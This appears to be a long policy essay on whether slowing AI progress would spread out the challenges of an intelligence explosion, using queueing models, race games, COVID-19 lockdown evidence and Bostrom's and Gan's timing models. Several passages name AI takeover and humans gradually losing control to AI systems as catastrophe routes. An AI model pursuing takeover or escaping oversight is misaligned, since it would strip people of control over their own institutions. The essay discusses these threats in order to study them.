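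The exact dates are less reliable because the companies set the thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in August 2026. Redefining a threshold can move an arrival date even if no model changes.

The evidence can also grow gradually while the official judgement stays the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry tasks. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains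 that nobody knows what score would have been enough. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, citing METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. That estimate was for a different internal model, although he considers the two reasonably close in capability.

A model can also cross a threshold without causing a social crisis. Rating a model Critical creates an immediate challenge for OpenAI, which has to decide on safeguards, but a hospital faces a crisis only if somebody uses such a model to shut down its computers. The table therefore shows when a developer thought certain dangers had become possible, and we can't use it to measure how far apart the resulting crises will be. We also can't tell from only three gaps between four different ratings whether arrivals are speeding up.

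In June 2026, Amodei wrote that serious cyber risks had already arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. OpenAI's ratings partly fit this order. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated models Critical only in cybersecurity, though its first rating at the less severe High level was in biology. Amodei's forecast gives no dates. He treats lasting job loss as a serious possibility rather than an established fact, and he wants governments to collect better data on it because they have information that AI companies lack. Unemployment would probably build up through many separate decisions by employers, so it may never have a clear arrival date.

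### Which grand challenges come early and which come late

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption well. They also expect that people could seize power with AI's help before AI could take over by itself, because a takeover is easier if powerful humans are willing to help. New weapons of mass destruction could also arrive before superintelligent AI can help deal with them. They think nanotechnology, which includes machines that build things atom by atom, and technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late. People could not settle other star systems until industry had spread into space.

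The early challenges are generally the hardest to delay individually. Someone who wants to spread propaganda needs little more than a good language model, which they may be able to download. Restricting access to AI won't stop a coup if the plotters already have access. Late challenges usually depend on factories, experiments or spacecraft, which add delays and give governments more opportunities to intervene. Delaying challenges individually is therefore likely to spread out the end of the cluster more than the beginning. That would still be useful, because an intelligence explosion would bunch the later challenges most tightly.

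Some late challenges are best addressed much earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Before the outcome is clear, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has little reason to share. Laws on space and on the treatment of digital minds could also become harder to agree on once somebody stands to lose a fortune from them.

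Governments can stagger some decisions by making them early instead of delaying the challenges. If they settle the basic rules for claiming asteroids while asteroid mining is still unprofitable, they will have one less negotiation during an intelligence explosion. But they have to choose carefully what to settle early. A detailed law on AI rights written before anyone understands whether AI systems can suffer could be worse than no law, especially if it were hard to change.

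## The argument for acting on the shared cause

Separate interventions would probably spread out the late challenges of an intelligence explosion better than the early ones. Slowing AI progress would affect all the challenges at once. *We Should Slow Down*, a 2026 blog post, briefly makes the usual argument for this, that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions, so society should slow down and give itself a chance to adapt.

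In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The challenges share a driver, which is growth in AI capability.
2. Slowing the driver would spread out their arrivals.
3. Response capacity would not slow down by the same proportion.
4. The extra time would be worth more than it cost.
5. Separate measures against each challenge would not achieve as much for the same effort.

The harms of slower progress, such as patients getting medicines later, are a large, separate subject. Each of the other four premises is open to a serious objection.

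### Whether the challenges share a driver

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Two of the five, takeover by AI and domination by whoever controls it, are also among MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges. In the other three, a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, a series of smaller disruptions might wear society down until it collapses, or people under competitive pressure might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer control their own institutions.

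Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these risks independent, meaning that the risks rest on different assumptions, so a good reason to dismiss one is not much of a reason to dismiss the others. This is compatible with a shared driver, and they accept that all five risks presuppose a large increase in AI capability. Some of the risks may even be negatively correlated. If AI turned out to be easy to control, for example, an AI takeover would be less likely, but a dictator could make better use of AI. The dates at which the dangers become possible could still shift earlier or later together, because each date depends on how fast capability grows.

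A critic could reply that capability is only a precondition for these dangers, and that politics determines when they become crises. For example, a government might start a preventive war before anyone has built AGI, because it believes its rival will have it in five years. Slowing AI would delay that war only if it also changed what the government believed.

However, a driver can affect when a crisis happens without being its only cause. Nuclear deterrence is much older than modern AI, and it works because a country that strikes first can expect retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could undermine deterrence. Autonomous weapons might destroy command centres or nuclear weapons. Better analysis of intelligence might reveal where submarines and missiles are hidden. Faster military decisions might leave no time for a call on a hotline, although AI could also make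 those decisions more reliable. Each of these threats requires sufficiently capable AI, so slower AI progress would probably delay them, even though the rivalry between nuclear powers has other causes.

### A backlog of eight challenges

In an earlier example, eight challenges arrived four months apart while capability grew by 15 points a year. Suppose that a government handles them one at a time, in order, and that each needs six months of undivided attention. The second challenge arrives when the government still has two months of work left on the first. Each later challenge waits two months longer than the one before it, so the eighth waits 14 months. If challenges arrive $a$ months apart and each takes $s$ months, challenge $n$ waits:

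$$w_n = (n-1) \times \max(0,\; s-a)$$

Slowing AI by 25% lengthens the interval from 4 months to about 5.3, and the eighth challenge waits less than 5 months. The wait falls by two-thirds because it depends on the difference between $s$ and $a$, which shrinks from 2 months to 0.7. Halving the speed removes the wait altogether, though slowing AI by a third would be enough.

Doubling the government's capacity also removes the wait, because each challenge then takes three months. Combining smaller changes also works. If AI slows by 20% and capacity rises by 20%, challenges arrive every five months and take five months each.

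| Change | Months between arrivals | Months to handle each | Wait for the eighth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| AI 25% slower | 5.3 | 6 | 4.7 |
| AI at half speed | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Capacity doubled | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AI 20% slower, capacity 20% higher | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AI at half speed, capacity halved | 8 | 12 | 28 |

In the last row, slowing AI also halves the government's capacity, and the eighth challenge waits 28 months. Capability grows by 17.5 points during that wait, the same as during the 14-month wait at full speed. The slowdown therefore gains nothing if the danger depends on how far AI has advanced, and makes things worse if it depends on how much time passes. But at half speed, the government still has no queue if it loses no more than a quarter of its capacity.

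Real governments can do several things at once. A health ministry can prepare for engineered pathogens while a defence ministry works on drones, which counts as more capacity in this model. But the ministries share one head of government and one parliament, and the hardest decisions need both. A government can also deal with the most urgent challenge first. That reduces the harm, but if every challenge takes six months, the eight waits still total 56 months.

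The model assumes that a slowdown stays in place. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that faster progress now might make the later explosion easier to manage. If developers find the easier improvements to AI software today, fewer will be left when AI starts doing the research, so computing power will limit the feedback loop sooner. By the same reasoning, slowing software research today could leave more improvements for AI to find in quick succession later. If AI runs at half speed for a year and then at twice its original speed, the eighth challenge waits 25 months instead of 14.

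This is a good objection to slowing AI too early, but it supports slowing AI during its fastest period. One way to do so, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is for a leading country and its allies to build a large lead, so that they can be cautious when progress is fastest. Another is to require safety tests before release, which could lower the peak rate of development.

The timing of a pause matters in a similar way. If developers pause for six months just after the fourth challenge arrives, the eighth waits 8 months instead of 14, because the government works through its backlog during the pause. A six-month pause before the first challenge delays all eight by six months and the eighth still waits 14 months, so an early pause helps only if the government uses it to prepare.

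### Whether institutions would slow down too

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that many social processes cannot be sped up at will. They argue that better AI would not be enough to keep AGI out of the hands of dangerous people, or to get China and the United States to agree on terms that would stop the loser of an AI race from starting a war. If AI progress were slower, parliaments would still debate at much the same pace, so they could do more before each new challenge arrived.

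A race may even reduce capacity. Companies and governments that fear rivals keep their research secret, which prevents the public from properly debating it.

However, AI could increase response capacity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that current language models can help groups deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future systems to forecast events better than the best human forecasters. They also imagine AI negotiators that could exchange their clients' secrets, agree on a deal and forget everything except the deal. Slowing AI would delay all of this help. If the help and the challenges both come from AI, slowing it might seem to achieve nothing, as in the last row of the table.

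The mistake here is to assume that slower AI progress makes officials less productive with the AI they have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the relevant point about safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. The same is true of officials who use AI advisers. Let $k(C)$ be the number of challenges a government can settle in a year with AI of capability $C$. The number it can settle while capability grows from $C_0$ to $C_1$ at $g$ points a year is:

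$$W = \frac{1}{g}\int_{C_0}^{C_1} k(C)\,dC$$

Halving $g$ doubles $W$, even if all of the government's capacity comes from AI. Suppose that a government can settle two challenges a year with today's AI and four a year with AI that is 20 points better, and that its capacity rises steadily in between. If AI improves by 15 points a year, the government reaches the higher capacity in 16 months and can settle four challenges in that time. If AI improves half as fast, the government takes 32 months and can settle eight.

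Slowing AI could still reduce capacity by making the problem seem less urgent. A student who gets a month's extension on an essay and starts a month later gains nothing. Politicians tend to act on emergencies that voters can see, so they might treat slower progress as a reason to put off decisions. The result would resemble the last row of the table, and better AI advisers would not prevent it.

Officials may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments could already get better advice from impartial experts but often choose advisers for their loyalty, shared ideology or personal connections. People also need time to learn which AI systems they can trust. Extra years might therefore improve decisions even if the advisers became no more capable.

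### The incentive to race

Even if the world would benefit from slower AI, a country might expect to lose by slowing down alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly against the view that powerful countries serve their own interests by racing to build AGI before their rivals. People who hold this view expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

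Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On the racers' view, each gets 2 if both race. A country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would be much more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. A country still does better by racing (4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races). The greater danger gives both countries more reason to reach an agreement, but each would still be tempted to break it.

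Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also question how much the winner would gain. Being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a rival. AI companies can't yet stop the most capable foreign intelligence services from stealing their models, and a country that feared defeat might sabotage its rival's data centres. These arguments make racing less attractive, but they may not persuade a government that is confident it can keep its secrets and protect its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, but that depends on whether the rival can see and trust the restraint.

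### Separate measures against each challenge

Governments might get most of the benefit of slower AI by dealing with a few challenges individually. In the backlog example, suppose good defences prevent the third and sixth challenges from becoming crises. The longest wait among the other six is then two months, a better result than slowing AI by 25%. The government also keeps the benefits of faster progress, and it doesn't have to restrain AI systems that design medicines to stop ones that design pathogens.

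This works less well if the government can prevent only late challenges, which are generally the easiest to act on separately. If it prevents the seventh and eighth instead, the sixth still waits ten months.

Separate delays also take more work to organise. To remove the queue without slowing AI, the government would have to delay the second challenge by two months, the third by four, and so on up to 14 months for the eighth. That means seven policies, each with its own laws, experts and opponents. Slowing AI by a third would also remove the queue, but it might well provoke more opposition than all seven policies together. Nobody has measured the effort either approach would take, so this premise has less support than the others.

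The argument for slowing AI is stronger when people don't know what the challenges are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most of the technologies an intelligence explosion would produce may be ones nobody has imagined. A government can't ban an unknown weapon, but slower AI progress would probably delay its invention.

Many separate measures also depend on being able to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI that a developer has built with the most capable AI that it could handle safely. Safety research raises the safe level, and tests show when the developer is about to exceed it. At that point the developer must stop or wait, or the test results make no difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ability to hold back "capability restraint", and they argue that much of current safety research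 would be far less useful without it. However, a developer that can stop when a test goes badly need not slow down the rest of the time, so their argument supports having the ability to stop more clearly than it supports slower development overall.

### Levers for other kinds of cluster

A coincidental cluster has no shared driver to slow, but people can still act on each separate cause and improve their response to whatever happens.

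MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving decisions in general because it would help with many grand challenges, including unforeseen ones. They suggest changing government hiring rules that reject skilled people for lacking formal qualifications, and paying experts more. AI tutors could keep politicians informed. Governments could also agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that they don't argue about it while it is happening. Unlike this definition, better-paid experts and better-informed politicians would also help in a bank run or an earthquake.

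In a chain reaction, people can also build firebreaks, which are barriers that stop one crisis from setting off another. Banks can hold more capital so that they survive when a borrower fails, and hospitals can keep generators in case the power grid goes down. Suppose that each crisis has a chance $p$ of setting off one more. The expected number of crises in the chain, including the first, is:

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

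If $p$ is 0.8, the average chain has five crises. Firebreaks that lower $p$ by a quarter, to 0.6, halve that average to 2.5.

Firebreaks do little to separate challenges that arrive together because of a shared driver. Stronger banks would not delay an engineered pathogen, for example, although they might stop the resulting epidemic from causing a financial crisis.

| | Slowing AI | Building response capacity | Firebreaks |
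|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges driven by AI | Arrive later and further apart | Wait less time for a decision | Arrive as before, but spread less |
| Coincidental clusters | Arrive as before, with less capable AI to help | Wait less time for a decision | Help only if one crisis worsens another |
| Chain reactions | Start later if AI drives the first crisis | May end before the next crisis begins | Become shorter |
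| Unforeseen challenges | Arrive later if AI drives them | Easier to handle if staff and funds are flexible | Spread less if the barrier works against many shocks |
| Main weakness | Delays benefits along with dangers | Takes years to build | Works only on the links that people protect |

Slowing AI could even make some crises worse. A flu virus can jump from pigs to people however fast AI develops, so slower progress may leave doctors without a tool that would have helped them find a treatment. Better-staffed health agencies would help whether the next epidemic came from a farm or a terrorist.

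Extra capacity is therefore useful in more situations, but it may not grow fast enough. If AI progress became ten times as fast in the backlog example, a new challenge would arrive every 12 days. The government would have to settle each one in 12 days instead of six months, which would take 15 times its original capacity. Better hiring and higher salaries could not plausibly achieve that. AI advisers might help much more, but only if officials used them well from the start.

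### Slowing an epidemic

In 2020, governments tried to slow the spread of COVID-19 so that hospitals could cope. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March by a team at Imperial College London, modelled the options for Great Britain and the United States. The model predicted that if people did nothing to avoid infection, 81% of them would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain. At the peak, patients would need over 30 times as many intensive-care beds as there were. Ferguson and colleagues considered this scenario unlikely, since people would probably change their behaviour without government orders.

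Their results depended heavily on how far governments slowed the virus. In a policy they called mitigation, people with symptoms would isolate, their households would quarantine, and people over 70 would avoid contact with others. This would cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds and deaths by half, but demand would still be at least eight times what hospitals could provide. Even if governments also doubled the number of intensive care beds, hospitals would have room for at most a quarter of the patients who needed them at the peak.

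The alternative, suppression, meant lowering the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) below one, so that the epidemic shrank. Ferguson and colleagues modelled a policy of isolation, household quarantine, social distancing for everyone, and school and university closures. If the government imposed the distancing and closures whenever new intensive-care cases passed 100 a week, demand would peak at about 1,800 beds, well within Great Britain's capacity of roughly 5,000. If it waited until new cases reached 400 a week, demand would peak at 4,900.

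In the backlog example, a 25% slowdown removed most of the wait because the government was only slightly too slow to keep up. Hospitals in the model were so far short of beds that even a large reduction in demand left most patients without one. Nobody knows which of these situations an intelligence explosion would resemble.

Measures to slow the virus could also reduce hospital capacity. Ferguson and colleagues warned that closing schools might keep some hospital staff at home to look after their children. Distancing did not have this drawback, and most hospital capacity did not depend on how fast the virus spread.

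In later research, the evidence that the measures slowed the virus is stronger than the evidence for how many lives they saved. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Imperial team estimated that measures in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by May 2020, and that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%. The team could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments had introduced them so close together.

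Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that the reproduction number falls even without any measures, because fewer people remain to be infected. This is true, but it can explain only a small part of the fall in the spring. If most people had already been infected, the virus could hardly have returned as strongly as it did in the autumn. Voluntary caution is a more plausible alternative explanation. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* studied 19 European countries that locked down, and reports that the number was still significantly above one before lockdown in 15 of them. In Denmark and Germany it had already fallen below one, so lockdown did not start the decline in every country.

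Early action seems to have mattered. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* (Dye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with fewer deaths had smaller populations and locked down earlier, and that the virus did not generally spread more slowly there by nature. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner.

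The inquiry's estimate is not independent evidence for the Imperial model, because it came from Ferguson's own team, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). The article also reports that two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. That average, taken across many lockdowns, doesn't show how much difference one week made while infections were growing rapidly in England, but the number of lives saved remains in dispute.

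When governments lifted the measures, the virus returned. In England, cases began to rise in late summer, after most restrictions had ended. By 30 October, English hospitals had 8,822 COVID-19 patients, about half the April peak, according to *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*. *SARS-CoV-2 European resurgence foretold* reports that more Europeans died of the disease in November than in April, and that governments imposed new lockdowns.

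Modellers had expected this. Ferguson and colleagues predicted that, without a vaccine, the better a country suppressed the first wave, the larger its later epidemic would be, because fewer people would have become immune. *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* projected that a partial relaxation of lockdown would keep hospitals within capacity, but that a large second wave would still follow in 2021 once the remaining measures ended.

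A lockdown can also make the number of infections fall, but AI developers would still have the models they have already trained even if they stopped training new ones. Slowing AI development is in that respect more like mitigation, because capability keeps growing and eventually crosses the same thresholds.

Delaying infections was especially valuable in 2020 because scientists were developing vaccines. Ferguson and colleagues expected that a vaccine might take 18 months or more, and that Great Britain would need social distancing for at least two-thirds of that time. Time gained by slowing AI would need a similar purpose, such as testing ways to control AI systems or negotiating a treaty on automated weapons. If AI progress returned to its old speed and institutions were no better prepared, the remaining challenges would start to accumulate again.

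## What slowing AI would cost and when it would backfire

Slowing AI would delay nearly everything it produces, including much that is good. Patients would wait longer for new medicines, and governments for AI advisers that could help with the grand challenges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. A society that grew rich from AI before the worst dangers arrived might therefore handle them more cautiously.

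Such losses can spread from one challenge to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a society that handles one grand challenge well to do better on the rest. If AI improved public reasoning, for instance, leaders would be less likely to mishandle new weapons out of ignorance. The fourth premise of the argument for slowing AI is that the extra time would be worth more than all these losses.

### How long existing people should wait

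In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal disease, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence isn't safe either.

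He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standpoint would also count everyone who might be born later, and he leaves that for future work.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they can expect another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

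$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any $x$ below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom cautions that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

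His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let that chance fall at a continuous rate $r$. The yearly death rate is $m_0 = 1/40$ before a successful launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after it. The wait that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

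If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. After that, another year of waiting would lose more life to aging and disease than it would save by making AI safer.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | 50%, with later years discounted by 3% a year |
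|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If future years of life count as much as present ones, the wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. When progress is very slow, waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. Discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future, favours waiting here because the centuries that superintelligence might add count for less, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight.

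Bostrom also considers how good those years would be. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the 11.3-year wait in the table would shrink to 6.7 years. It would rise again to 8.4 years if people were as reluctant to gamble with their lifespans as health economists usually find them to be.

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls by 10% a year during five years of development. Once the system is finished, the risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. The first 3.6 months with the finished system therefore reduce the risk by the same proportion as almost three and a half years of earlier research.

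With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause in this scenario is those 3.6 months. If developers could also speed up the first stage, they would do best to build AGI immediately and then hold it back for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy follows largely from the contrast between 70% and 10%, which he assumed for illustration. If researchers could learn nearly as much from today's systems as from AGI, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

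### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

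Bostrom says he is only exploring one standpoint, but Häggström accuses him of using that statement to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. Working out what a moral view implies is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom clearly states the limits of his analysis. The fear is still reasonable, because a slogan about speed is easier to remember than a list of assumptions.

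In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. Measured by average life expectancy, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept the second launch, so the measure must leave out something most people care about.

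Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that wanting a later launch for the sake of one's grandchildren roughly cancels out wanting an earlier one for the sake of one's parents. His argument doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue for its own sake.

If future generations count equally, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than whether humanity survives. Suppose that other dangers have a chance $h$ of destroying humanity each year. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is greatest if the launch happens when its risk has fallen to:

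$$p = \frac{h}{h + r}$$

If $h$ is 0.1% and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is just under 1%. That takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 when only existing people count. If $h$ is 1%, the best wait is about 17 years. Bostrom similarly concluded in 2003 that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they make extinction less likely.

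However, a permanent pause could be almost as bad for future generations as extinction, if superintelligence would make their lives far better. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The chance of reaching a good future then falls from 80% to 76.5%.

Bostrom's models also fit a crisis cluster poorly, because their only AI disaster is extinction at launch. They don't include a dictator who takes power with AI's help or a bad settlement of the rights of digital minds. In one variation, new weapons or wars double the death rate once AGI is possible, which somewhat shortens the best pause. But the model treats the higher death rate as fixed. If a pause gave governments time to prevent some of those wars, the length of the pause would affect the death rate.

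### Danger per month and danger per step

Bostrom treats the danger from AI as a single gamble at launch. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides it into two parts. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. If safety research makes no progress, the total hazard as capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 is:

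$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Here $\dot F$ is the speed of progress, $h$ is the state hazard, and $k$ is the step hazard. Halving the speed doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so slower progress is more dangerous unless people use the time to make AI safer.

Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI develops at full speed, with each source contributing half of the hazard. The chance would rise to 87.5% if AI developed at half speed and was no safer at any given level of capability.

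The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and asks whether a regulator could keep the hazard below a fixed monthly limit without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Even if the lab spent all its computing power on safety, it would need at least 17 months of research. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

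Gan took the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the productivity figure to the same group's judgements, so these results show what the group's views imply and are not independent estimates. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median risk estimates are only 5% to 10%. At a 5% risk, every wait in the table of Bostrom's results is under a year.

### Rebound after a pause

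A pause can leave less time between later challenges. Companies may keep building data centres and researchers may keep finding better training methods during the pause, so developers have far more to work with when it ends. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

In the example with eight challenges, capability grows by 15 points a year and the challenges arrive every four months, from month 4 to month 32. Suppose developers pause for a year at the start and capability then grows by 30 points a year. The first challenge arrives in month 14, ten months later than it would have without the pause, but the others follow every two months. The sixth arrives in month 24, the same month as without the pause, and the eighth arrives in month 28, four months earlier than without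 it.

If a government needs six months for each challenge, the eighth would wait 28 months, compared with 14 without the pause. To bring the wait back to 14 months, the government would have to use the year to cut its handling time to four months per challenge.

Gan assumes that the computing power available to AI developers doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, which makes a doubling of speed within a year plausible. But progress would then have accelerated without the pause too. If the speed doubles every year in both cases, the pause delays the first challenge by about ten months and the eighth by about five. No challenge arrives earlier than it would have without the pause, but all eight arrive within about nine months instead of fourteen and a half. A pause would bring a challenge forward only if it left developers with more hardware or better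 methods than they would have had by that date anyway.

A rebound is also avoidable. In Gan's model, a lab that normally uses half of its computing power to improve its models could, after waiting a year, develop at the original pace with only an eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety research. In one version, the lab devotes the first year entirely to safety, then follows the original schedule a year late while still using all its spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed.

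The lab's customers would get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If research were as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough to stay below the hazard limit, and customers would lose about 4%. Either plan requires someone to enforce limits after the pause, when the temptation to use all the new hardware would be greatest. Inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell how many better training methods a company has saved up.

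### Starting earlier to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, because using up the easier software improvements now could make it slower at its peak. Governments would also have longer to use good AI advice before the hardest challenges arrived.

Suppose capability would otherwise grow by 5 points a year for four years and then by 60 points a year. The first four of the eight challenges would arrive a year apart and the last four a month apart, and the eighth would wait 20 months for a decision. If an earlier start made growth a steady 10 points a year instead, a challenge would arrive every six months and none would wait. The eighth would arrive in month 48, only four months sooner.

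The main objection is that this leaves less time to prepare. The fourth challenge would now arrive after two years instead of four, so a treaty to deal with it that took three years to negotiate would be a year late instead of a year early. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out that superintelligence might not greatly speed up negotiations, and that replacing leaders and training officials can take years.

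The proposal could also fail to lower the peak. It relies on using up software improvements while hardware remains scarce. If impressive early results led investors to pay for more chips, the explosion could start sooner and be just as fast.

### Relying on one lever

A government that badly designs a rule on drones may still handle pathogens well, but a mistake in controlling the pace of AI affects every challenge. Suppose any policy has a 20% chance of failing completely. If a government has eight policies, one for each of eight challenges, and their failures are independent, the chance that all eight fail is about one in 390,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 83%. If it relies on a single policy for all eight challenges, both chances are 20%. The single policy is therefore worse if society can recover from a few failures but not from eight, and better if failing at any one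 challenge would be fatal.

Whoever controls the pace of AI development could also abuse that power. An agency that can inspect every large data centre and stop any training run could hold back the government's opponents while letting its allies continue. Bostrom warns that strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also worries about exemptions for national security, which could move AI work into military projects with less public oversight and make a coup easier. An international ban without such exemptions would reduce this danger but require more intrusive enforcement.

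A pause might also last too long. Bostrom compares the decision to launch to getting into cold water, where a swimmer can keep waiting a little longer. Powerful people who are neither old nor ill might repeatedly prefer to wait, and their successors could do the same. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single body that controlled all AI development could postpone the launch indefinitely.

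If only some developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most rules strict enough to slow the peak would need international agreement, because without it, the rules could favour the countries that ignored them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a case in which the developers who worry most about their rivals' poor safety have the strongest incentive to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, pausing becomes a country's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

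Both conclusions can be right in different situations. A country that thinks superintelligence would be equally dangerous whoever built it gains little by building it first. If it instead believes its own version would be much safer than its rival's, fear of catastrophe gives it a reason to hurry.

### A steady slowdown, an early pause or a late pause

A steady slowdown is the simplest way to space out challenges, because nobody has to choose the right moment to stop. But it delays the benefits of today's weaker systems along with those of superintelligence, and it leaves people exposed to each generation of models for longer. Careful developers would also have to resist competitive pressure for years. Progress rebounds only if someone lifts the limits suddenly or developers stop obeying them.

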